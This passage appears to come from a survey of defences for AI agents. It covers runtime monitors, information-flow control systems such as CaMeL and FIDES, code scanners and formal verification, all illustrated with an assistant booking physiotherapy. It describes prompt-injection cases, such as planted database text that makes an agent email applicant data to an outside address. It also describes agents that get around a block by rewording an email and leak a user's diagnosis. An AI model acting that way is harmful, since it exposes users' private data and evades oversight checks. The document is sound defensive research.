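Aegis's error rate of 1.2% applies to single calls, but Ana cares about whole tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance that Aegis wrongly stops at least one call in a harmless task of ten is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^{10} \approx 0.114$$

About 11% of tasks would be interrupted. This estimate is rough because it is based on six errors in 500 calls. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, which means that between 5% and 23% of tasks would be interrupted.

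The errors are probably correlated. If a filter wrongly flags something in the clinic's address as an attack, Ana will have trouble with every booking while other users have none. The harmless calls in the test were database queries, file reads, requests to other programs and text processing, so an assistant that mostly sends emails and makes payments could have a quite different error rate.

Stricter settings can block many harmless actions. *Parallax* (2026) also reports a test run by the system's own developers, in which it blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 harmless actions. Its strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the harmless actions. At that rate, it would interrupt 99% of tasks that take ten calls.

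### Writing the rules

These systems apply a rule exactly as someone wrote it, including its mistakes. The first rule for Ana's assistant requires an earlier approval for at least the same amount, but it doesn't cancel the approval after a payment. The assistant could therefore pay 55 euros twice on one approval of 60, or pay the wrong clinic. A better rule would tie each approval to one payment and one payee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete, even though people can easily get them wrong.

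A language model can write formal rules quickly. In *ActPlane* (2026), GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into formal rules in 34 minutes. All of them compiled by the second attempt, though a rule that compiles may still forbid the wrong thing. Of these policies, 28% needed a condition about what had happened before or since.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) applied a tougher standard to 372 policies by also requiring each rule to allow a request that it should allow and refuse one that it should refuse. A Claude model met this standard for 15.3% of the policies when asked directly, and for 50.3% when the work was split into stages. Asking directly did poorly mainly because the model produced a usable rule for only 77 policies. About three quarters of those rules passed, and an operator can notice a missing rule more easily than a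 wrong one.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87.3% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.6% (the share of flagged cases that were really risky) and a recall of 71% (the share of risky cases flagged). Elsewhere they describe the 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall, so it isn't clear whether the rules more often missed risky cases or flagged safe ones. One rule protected only the system files named in the examples, leaving others exposed, and another banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

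A model may also skip part of a policy. The compiler in *NOMOS* (2026) found candidate rules in six of eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of twelve sections of a shop's. It also produced five candidates that attached a clause about insurance to a tool for changing flights, which had no insurance setting. A program can detect the insurance error by comparing the rule with the tool's definition. A skipped section is harder to detect, because a test based on the extracted rules won't cover it either.

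Rules can also come from records of earlier runs. Agent-Sentry learns which sequences of actions are normal and flags departures from them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it stops 94.3% of successful attacks and lets 95.1% of harmless runs through. It therefore blocks 4.9% of harmless runs, compared with the estimated 11% of tasks that Aegis interrupts. But normal behaviour isn't necessarily permitted. If Ana's assistant has always told her manager too much, another such email will look normal.

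Models also draw wrong lessons from failures. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026), two models wrote 32 pieces of advice for agents playing text-based games. Only two pieces were badly formed, but nine had the wrong goal or confused cause and effect. The advice was meant to improve play, so the error rate may not apply to security rules.

### Why the second email gets through

Even a correct version of the attachment rule would allow action 10, because the diagnosis is now in the message text. Nothing in the event connects those words with the letter the assistant opened at action 3.

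Other tests have found the same gap. Kekatos and colleagues ran their general rules on R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records, and flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe ones. Most of those they missed were unsafe because of what a text contained, such as private information or bad advice. In *Sapien* (2026), 82.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that the policy engine failed to stop were "semantic", meaning they misused calls the policy permitted. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot prevent such attacks.

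The operator could add a check for the name of the diagnosis, but the assistant might write "the problem with her knee" instead. A second model could judge the text. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a model to turn text into labels, then applies formal rules to the labels. The rules are exact, but they can give the wrong result if a label is wrong.

Temporal logic offers a way to stop action 10 without reading the email. After a block, the assistant could be required to ask Ana before it writes to the same person again:

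$$\square\, \forall p.\ \big(\mathit{send}(p) \rightarrow \neg\,(\neg\, \mathit{ask}(p) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \mathit{blocked}(p))\big)$$

Action 9 produces the event `blocked(manager)`. The assistant hasn't asked Ana since then, so action 10 breaks the rule. Progent's default response to a block encourages the agent to keep trying instead of asking the user. It returns an error message that ends "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps the agent recover from a false alarm, but it could also prompt the rewording that exposed Ana's diagnosis.

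The rule about blocks wouldn't help if the assistant had written the second email first. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) observes that enforcement depends on the information available at the point of the check. To stop that email, the monitor would need labels that stay with the data and show that some of the email's words came from the referral letter.

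## Tracking personal data through the agent

Information-flow control attaches labels of this kind to data and carries them along whenever a program copies or combines the data. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for operating systems that held documents at several levels of secrecy, and later built it into programming languages. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the versions for AI agents back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

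A label can list the people who may read something. Suppose the label on Ana's calendar lists only Ana, while the label on the referral letter lists Ana, her doctor and both clinics. A result inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it. If a program computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read $z$:

$$\mathrm{readers}(z) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

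A text that draws on both the calendar and the letter is therefore for Ana alone. The check comes at the exit, where a program may send data $d$ to a set of recipients $R$ only if all of them are among its readers:

$$R \subseteq \mathrm{readers}(d)$$

Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. The system can then refuse a payment if a stranger's email influenced it at all, which protects against instructions hidden in the email.

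### Why labels spread in a language model

In an ordinary program, the code shows what each result depends on. For example, the line `total = price + fee` uses only the price and the fee. A language model computes every token from its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context mattered. The safe rule is therefore to give each output the labels of everything the model has read. Every piece of data then ends up with every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

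Ana's assistant reads her calendar at action 1, so from then on only Ana may read anything it writes. At action 4 it tries to ask a clinic about prices. The check blocks the question because the clinic isn't allowed to read her calendar, so the booking fails before the assistant has done anything wrong.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions. Its harmless part has 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace (*AgentDojo*, 2024). Adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o reduced its success on the Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

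Some of the loss depends on how developers arrange a system. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems that varied in size, connections between agents, and allocation of tools. These choices greatly affected how far labels spread, but good design alone could not fully prevent the loss. Someone or something must also be able to remove labels, which is called declassification.

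### CaMeL: write the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses one language model to plan and another to read, so private or untrusted data never enters the planner's context. For Ana's note, the planner might write this program:

```
slot   = clinic_agent("Book physiotherapy, Thursday, at most 60 euros")
letter = open_letter(search_mail("physiotherapy referral"))
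note   = reader("Write a short note for my manager", slot, letter)
send_email(to="manager", body=note)
```

CaMeL then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the letter and never will.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. For each value, it records where the value came from and who may read it.
3. In the third line, the reader model receives the letter and writes the note. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the letter could spoil the note but couldn't make the reader pay anyone.
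4. Before the last line, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policy. The note carries the letter's label, which doesn't list the manager, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

The label doesn't depend on the note's exact wording. "The problem with her knee" has the same label as the name of the diagnosis, because both came from the reader after it had the letter. This closes the gap that let action 10 past the attachment rule. It also gives an auditor a recorded link from the letter to the email, which the trace tree lacked.

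However, the method can also block harmless notes. If the reader had written only "I'm away on Thursday", the interpreter would have blocked that too. A better plan would leave the letter out of the third line, but the note would still carry the label of the clinic's reply, and that label might not list the manager either. In that case, either the operator would have to mark appointment times as shareable or the planner would have to write the note from Ana's request alone.

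*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that the plan allows, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Data the agent reads may decide which branch of the plan it takes, but can't add a branch. This guarantee alone wouldn't help Ana, because an email to her manager is part of the legitimate plan. Only the policy on data stops that email, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such a policy.

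CaMeL assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that the labels and policies are correct. The planner also needs the format of every tool's output in advance, and it can't handle a request such as "do what my doctor's letter says", where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

CaMeL's software also has gaps. Suppose a plan sets the subject line to "Back on Friday" and changes it only if the letter mentions surgery. If it doesn't, the subject line keeps its unrestricted label, although it now reveals that the letter doesn't mention surgery. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports faults in how CaMeL tracks labels, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe missed dependencies of this kind. CaMeL can also leak information when a plan fails, because it starts again with clean labels even though the error message may depend on private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL*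 (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python in which CaMeL writes plans with a simpler language that is easier to analyse.

Tests disagree about how many tasks CaMeL can still complete:

- *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.
- In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded.
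- In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), the model Qwen-turbo completed 20.6% of tasks without protection and 11.3% with CaMeL.
- On the banking tasks alone, *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that switching on the data policies halved CaMeL's success rate to 37.5%.

The three reruns come from developers of competing systems, who had less reason to make CaMeL perform well. CaMeL's effect on performance also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, where it lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Without CaMeL, those two completed 88.7% and 73.2% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL is also slow. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 26.6 seconds per run with CaMeL and 4.3 seconds with its own system.

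### FIDES: hide the data behind names

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does:

1. The planner's context starts with the label "trusted and public", because it holds only the user's request and the operator's instructions.
2. When a tool returns data with a stricter label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only a name, such as `#letter_0`.
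3. The planner can pass that name to another tool. FIDES fills in the content just before the call, and the content keeps its own label.
4. The planner can also put a question about the variable to an isolated model. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label.
5. If the planner has to see the content itself, it can open the variable. Its context then takes on the stricter label, which restricts what it may do afterwards.

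An operator can relax the rules for answers that carry very little information. For example, the operator might let the planner see a yes-or-no answer to "Does the letter ask for a specialist?", because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means private data doesn't flow directly anywhere its label forbids. The guarantee doesn't cover what somebody can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant opened the letter and then contacted only clinics that treat torn ligaments, anyone who saw those requests could guess the diagnosis. A stricter property would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something private.

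The guarantee also depends on the starting labels. FIDES treats the user's own message as public unless the operator changes the default, so it would not have protected Ana's diagnosis if she had typed it into the request. In the tests, Costa and colleagues used each email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it.

The table shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed in their tests:

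| Tasks | No protection | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average success across the four groups falls from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Hiding data therefore recovers only part of the success lost to the checks. It lowers success in the travel tasks, because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1 handled them better, raising success on those tasks from 41% to 68%.

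Against the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but no checks, 21 succeeded. With the checks on, AgentDojo still recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that none was real.

### Stopping the second email

The rule for sending data out in these tests matters a great deal for Ana. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool could send data out if every recipient was allowed to read it, or if the planner had decided on the call in a trusted context. The second condition treats a disclosure as intentional if no untrusted data could have prompted it.

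Under that rule, FIDES could let action 10 through. Ana's request for a note to her manager is trusted, so if the letter stays hidden in a variable while the isolated model writes the note, the planner's context remains trusted and the email passes. The rule makes sense against attackers, but nobody attacked Ana, so the operator has to apply the first condition to every email to protect her. FIDES would then stop action 10, but the success rates in the table don't measure how many harmless emails it would also stop.

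The operator can also ask Ana instead of refusing outright. With the labels, the operator can tell her that the text draws on her referral letter and that her manager isn't among the letter's readers, which makes the question much more useful than a general request for approval. She could then approve the email, reject it or have the assistant write a note without using the letter.

Kolluri and colleagues study how often an agent would have to ask for approval. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to protected agents, because an unprotected agent scores well only if it may do anything without asking, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask before most actions that have consequences. When no approvals were available, an ordinary o3-mini agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

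Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid forbidden steps. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total across the tasks it completed, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. These figures assume that a person would approve every harmless request and spot every attack, an assumption they didn't test with real users.

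Prudentia's users can also declare a document trustworthy once instead of approving each action based on it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for confidentiality, because whether to reveal something private depends on the situation. That seems right for Ana, who might approve sending the letter to a new physiotherapist but would not want that approval to cover every later email.

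### Other successors

Several systems from 2026 try to let agents complete more tasks. PACT, the system in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, checks each argument of a tool call according to its role. For example, a stranger's text may appear in the body of an email but may not determine the recipient. With three stronger models, PACT blocked every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, which was 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. But the rule is designed to stop attackers, so it would not have prevented the disclosure of Ana's diagnosis, which was in the body of a message to the correct recipient.

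Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its data policies on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. *SPA* (2026) checks the labels through a whole plan before any tool runs, and keeps them on data that the agent stores for later requests. The stored labels would matter if the assistant remembered the letter and wrote to the manager again a month later. When a step is blocked, *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue, such as obtaining a required approval.

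Action 6 raises a different problem, because labels can get lost when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

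Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL works only if both agents use it. Ana's assistant could send a label with the booking, but it couldn't make the clinic's agent follow it.

AgentDojo is also becoming less useful for comparing defences. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), all the models tested resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks when CaMeL or a rival system ran with its policies turned off. But stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, so these results don't show that the models are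 safe.

Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to them. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan for every pop-up and login page in advance. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. A fake cookie notice could still steer it into the wrong branch. The paper leaves out data policies because a policy, like a gateway, can't determine from a click alone what the click will do.

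### When a flow is appropriate

A list of readers is a rough substitute for what Ana actually cares about. Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory behind the tests by Goel and Gurevych, describes it more fully. To judge a flow, one has to know who sends what about whom to whom, and under which norm:

| Part of the flow | Referral to the clinic | Note to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's doctor | The assistant, for Ana |
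| Recipient | The clinic | Her manager |
| Person concerned | Ana | Ana |
| Information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis |
| Norm | Clinicians receive what they need for treatment | An employer needs to know when she is away |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No |

The letter's label specifies who may receive it but not for what purpose. It would let the assistant send the whole letter to the first clinic, even though the assistant only asked that clinic for a price. It would also stop the assistant from sending the letter to Ana's employer, even if the employer had a good reason to ask for medical evidence and Ana wanted to provide it.

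*Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters aren't enough and that an agent has to work out how much information serves the purpose. The agent can leave out a detail or replace it with something more general. For Ana's manager, "I have a medical appointment on Thursday" would probably have been enough. A model has to choose that wording because a label can't produce it.

### How often agents disclose too much

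*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested web agents on a narrower standard, data minimisation, which allows an agent to use potentially sensitive information only if the task requires it. The benchmark simulates whole tasks on realistic websites. Asking a model what it would do can give a different impression of its behaviour. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude models all tended to use sensitive information they didn't need. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the leaks.

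Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. On AgentCIBench, the stress test by Goel and Gurevych, most agents leaked in more than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked much less often, but if its rate were similar in ordinary use, it would still be too high for an assistant that writes several emails a day.

The two benchmarks also define a mistake differently. If an absence form required a reason, disclosing Ana's diagnosis might be necessary to complete the task but still inappropriate. Data minimisation would allow the disclosure, while contextual integrity might not. Goel and Gurevych warn that such judgements vary between cultures, organisations and users, and recommend adapting the norms to the people who will use the agent.

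Neither benchmark measures how well CaMeL or FIDES would prevent these mistakes. AgentDojo doesn't measure it either, since it counts successful attacks.

### What code enforces and what a model judges

Label-tracking systems combine strict rules with judgements that may be wrong. For Ana's email, the division looks like this:

| Question | Who or what decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
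| Did the letter go into the text? | Code, by tracking inputs | It misses an indirect dependence |
| May the manager read data with this label? | Code, from the list of readers | The operator wrote the wrong list |
| Which label does the letter get? | An operator's rule or a model | A wrong label passes every later check |
| Does the finished text reveal the diagnosis? | A model or Ana | Either may overlook a hint |
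| Should the manager know? | Ana, or a model that guesses her wishes | She approves without reading |

Code can reliably settle the first two if all data passes through it. Many attempts to make label tracking less restrictive rely on a model's judgement again, because code can't settle the last two.

*Sightline* (2026), for example, estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the labels of the others. With an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs. It might correctly release a note that said only "away on Thursday", but might also release one that hinted at the diagnosis. Similarly, PACT blocked every attack when it had perfect information about where each argument came from, but blocked only 96.3% with two of the models when software had to infer this.

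Costa and colleagues mention another shortcut: marking a document as trusted after a filter finds no hidden instructions in it. They warn that relying on such filters weakens the guarantee. An auditor who finds Ana's diagnosis in her manager's inbox would therefore need the log to show every change of label and whether a fixed rule, a model or Ana made it.

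## Verifying code and workflows before the agent runs

Runtime monitors and label tracking rely on code that an operator writes before the assistant starts, and that code can have faults too. Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will write, but the harness, tools, permissions and order of steps are ordinary software. Static analysis searches that software for risky patterns without running it. Model checking explores every state a simplified version of the system can reach, and a proof can cover every possible input.

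### Following model output into a dangerous call

Suppose one of the assistant's tools looks up free slots in a database:

```
@tool
def find_slots(clinic):
    query = "SELECT * FROM slots WHERE clinic = '" + clinic + "'"
    return cursor.execute(query)
```

The language model supplies the value of `clinic`. If a message hidden in Ana's mail gets it to supply database code instead of a name, the database may run that code and return other patients' bookings. Taint tracking finds such faults by marking untrusted data and following it through the program. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, present a scanner that does this in four stages:

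1. It marks the sources of untrusted data, such as a tool's parameters and the replies of a language model.
2. It works out how values pass from one variable to another.
3. It looks for sanitisers, which are operations that make data safe. One example is sending the clinic's name to the database separately from the query.
4. It checks whether marked data can reach a sink, an operation that could do damage, such as running a command or a database query.

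In `find_slots`, the mark passes from `clinic` to `query` and reaches the database, so the scanner reports a fault.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 for findings inside a tool. A sanitiser multiplies that score by 0.20, lowering it to 0.18, below the 0.30 needed for a report. But Agent Audit also counts a type check as a sanitiser. By this arithmetic, a developer could suppress the warning by checking that `clinic` is text, even though malicious database code is also text.

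Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 faults in a benchmark that its developers built, with six false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11. Part of the difference comes from MCP configuration files, which Agent Audit checks for problems such as a tool server with access to too many files. It scanned about 22,000 lines of code in 0.87 seconds, fast enough to run after every change. However, it follows data only within a single function, so it would lose track of the query if `find_slots` passed it to a second function to run.

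Nian and colleagues, who include all three developers of Agent Audit, report using it to scan six well-known open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. Tool misuse accounted for 64%, mainly tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier, so some of the others may be false alarms. Some findings may also reflect intended behaviour, because three of the projects (OpenHands, SWE-agent and CodeAct) exist to run code that a language model writes.

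Nian and colleagues use these security findings only as indirect evidence about auditability. They argue that a tool with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records. That is plausible if an attacker can use the tool to change the log, but `find_slots` could still log every query in full, including a malicious one, and a tool without security faults could log nothing. For Ana, a scan should check whether the email tool logs each message and whether the payment tool has a place to record an approval. Nian and colleagues suggest such checks, but the 617 findings don't measure how often projects would fail them.

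A static finding also doesn't prove that the fault can cause harm. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that a scanner can't determine whether the language model would ever call the faulty tool, or whether a permission check would stop the call. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests recording what agents do in representative runs and using the records to filter or rank the findings.

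### Searching every state of the booking

Model checking needs a formal model, a simplified description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the language model can be represented in this formal model as a "non-deterministic oracle". The checker tries every action that the surrounding code permits, without predicting which one the language model will choose.

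Suppose the operator wants Ana to approve the exact price once the clinic has reserved a slot. Three facts are enough for a small formal model: whether a slot is reserved ($r$), whether Ana has approved the price ($a$) and whether the assistant has paid ($p$). The code permits the following actions:

- Reserve, if there is no reservation.
- Approve, if there is a reservation but no approval.
- Pay, if there is a reservation but no payment.

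The rule is that there must be an approval whenever there is a payment:

$$\square\,(p \rightarrow a)$$

The checker starts with all three facts false and tries every permitted action in every state it finds:

| State | Reserved | Approved | Paid | Permitted actions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | Reserve (to state 1) | Kept |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Approve (to 2), pay (to 3) | Kept |
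| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Pay (to 4) | Kept |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Approve (to 4) | Broken |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Kept |

State 3 breaks the rule, and the checker returns the shortest route to it, which is to reserve and then pay. The developer forgot to make payment depend on approval. Tests could easily miss this mistake, because the assistant might happen to ask Ana first every time. Once the code requires an approval before payment, state 3 is unreachable and the rule holds whatever the language model outputs.

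That conclusion applies only to what the formal model includes. This model has no action in which a clinic changes its price after Ana has approved it. If that can happen, the real assistant might pay a price she never saw, even though the checker found no errors. Adding detail makes the search larger, since $n$ yes-or-no facts allow up to $2^n$ states. That is about a million states for twenty facts and about a trillion for forty.

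Developers can avoid writing the formal model by hand if their toolkit already defines the agent's steps as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph automatically from four such toolkits. To check that the agent cannot reach the payment step without human approval, it removes every human step from the graph and searches for a remaining path from the start to the payment, which would bypass approval.

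Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows they had written, some with deliberate faults. It found structural faults, such as dead ends, in five workflows and found that ten had no human step. In one workflow, it also found a missing review after an email draft, which ten random runs hadn't revealed.

Agentproof can still give wrong results. In LangGraph, one of the four toolkits, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a step called `ask_ana`. Its sample rule for software releases requires approval after the release, so the same rule for payments would accept an approval given after the payment, although the path check described above requires approval first. The method is also less useful for an assistant like Ana's, which runs in a loop and may call any tool at any point. Agentproof would find a path to payment without approval, and the operator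 would have to add the approval requirement to the harness.

### Checking the protocols between agents

A correct workflow can still depend on a protocol that leaves something out. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked five agent protocols, including MCP. It described each in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system may change from one state to the next, and searched the states with the program TLC. *AgentRFC* (2026) explains that TLC explores every reachable state of a version of the system with fixed size limits. Here the limit was 12 operations.

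Of the 45 checks that applied, 35 revealed a gap, and tests on real software confirmed 12 of these. None of the five protocols guaranteed a complete audit record. For example, MCP only recommends logging security events, so software can follow the specification without logging them.

Zheng and colleagues found 30 more failures when they combined protocols in pairs. In one, text that arrives through MCP influences what an agent delegates through a second protocol, and neither protocol makes anyone responsible for preventing this. A search limited to 12 operations can prove that such a fault exists, but a pass is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a violation might take more than 12 operations.

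Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* by using Tamarin, a prover that can cover any number of simultaneous sessions. They assume that nobody can break the cryptography, but that an attacker controls the network and the agent may send any request the protocol permits. They examined 86 cases in four payment protocols and found 40 previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2.

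One of the AP2 problems could affect Ana's payment. When a company uses AP2's software library to check a closed payment mandate, the expected checkout hash is an optional argument. If a developer leaves it out, the check can accept a mandate for a different checkout. Jiang and colleagues added the missing condition to their formal model and proved that the repaired version keeps the rule. They don't claim that companies using AP2 are vulnerable, since other software may compare the hashes.

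Computing time was not a serious obstacle in any of these studies. Agentproof's structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, TLC found each violation in under five minutes, and Tamarin completed all its checks in about 100 seconds. The human work is harder to reduce. The Tamarin models contain nearly 12,000 lines, and people had to compare them with the protocols' documents because Tamarin can't check whether a model matches the real protocol.

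*MASTA* (2026) has language-model agents write Tamarin models and sends them corrections based on the prover's results. This could make the method available to people who don't know Tamarin, but the model still has to be compared with the actual protocol, because a formal model can pass every check and still describe the wrong protocol.

### Proving a rule for every input

To show that a payment limit holds, a program has to be right for every possible amount. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model turn a written request into a small policy program and a set of conditions it must meet. For Ana's budget, the program could be:

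```
def allow_payment(amount, limit):
    return amount <= limit
```

The conditions form a contract, with what must be true before the program runs on the left and what must be true afterwards on the right:

$$\{\,\mathit{limit} \geq 0\,\}\ \ \mathit{allow\_payment}\ \ \{\,\mathit{result} \rightarrow \mathit{amount} \leq \mathit{limit}\,\}$$

If the limit isn't negative, the policy program may return "true" only for an amount within that limit. A verifier called Nagini tries to prove this for all values. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work. Once the proof succeeds, the agent's software runs the program before each action.

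This contract is incomplete because a program that refused every payment would also satisfy it. It needs a second condition that requires the program to allow payments within the limit.

No attack succeeded against VeriGuard on ASB, a benchmark also used to test Progent, with any of the four language models tested. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The results therefore support writing policies as code and testing them, but are weak evidence for adding the proof.

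A proven policy can also reach the wrong decision. In a test of rules for web agents, between 95.1% and 97.2% of VeriGuard's decisions were correct. One possible source of error is the language model that reads the agent's text and fills in the policy's arguments. If it reads 550 euros as 55, `allow_payment` will run correctly but check the wrong amount. For payments, the operator could avoid this by taking the amount directly from the tool call.

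Permissions suit proof better, because a service can often take the relevant facts from its own data. *Cedar* (2024) presents a language for writing permissions, developed at Amazon Web Services. Two rules for Ana's assistant might be:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant", action == Action::"pay",
        resource == Clinic::"second")
when { context.amount <= 60 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
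unless { context.approved };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Software can translate the rules into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how the solver compares two sets of rules by searching for a request $q$ that one set allows and the other refuses:

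$$\exists q:\ \mathrm{allowed}_1(q) \neq \mathrm{allowed}_2(q)$$

If no such request exists, the two sets always give the same decision. To check Ana's limit, the operator could add a rule that forbids payments above 60 euros and compare the two versions. If the new rule changes nothing, the original rules already enforced the limit for every payee and amount.

Cedar's designers restricted the language so that the translation is exact and the solver's question is always decidable. They also described Cedar in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and proved important properties of its design. The engine that makes the decisions is separate software written in Rust, so these proofs alone don't show that the engine follows the design.

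The rules also depend on the data the service supplies. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so if the payment service leaves out the `approved` field, the `forbid` rule fails and the `permit` rule lets the payment through. Cedar can check rules against a schema that lists the available fields, as *AutoCedar* (2026) describes, but the service still has to send them. Putting the approval condition in the `permit` rule would be safer, because an error there leads to a refusal.

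Some researchers are applying proof to larger parts of agent systems. *μACP* (2026) defines a small language with only four types of message between agents, and its proofs took about 20 seconds to check. *Lean4Agent* (2026) provides a Lean library for proving properties of whole workflows and of recorded runs. Its claim that temporal logic can't express rules that depend on data is too broad, because extended versions of the logic can compare amounts, as the payment rule for Ana's runtime monitor did.

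### What Ana meant

None of these proofs would have stopped the email at action 10, because a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and "do what Ana meant" has no specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI makes it worse by producing code faster than people can review it.

Better language models don't remove this objection. If a model writes a faulty proof, the proof checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model. But a wrong specification can pass because the checker has nothing to compare it with. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) therefore argues that as agents improve at writing code and proofs, the main difficulty becomes writing the right specification.

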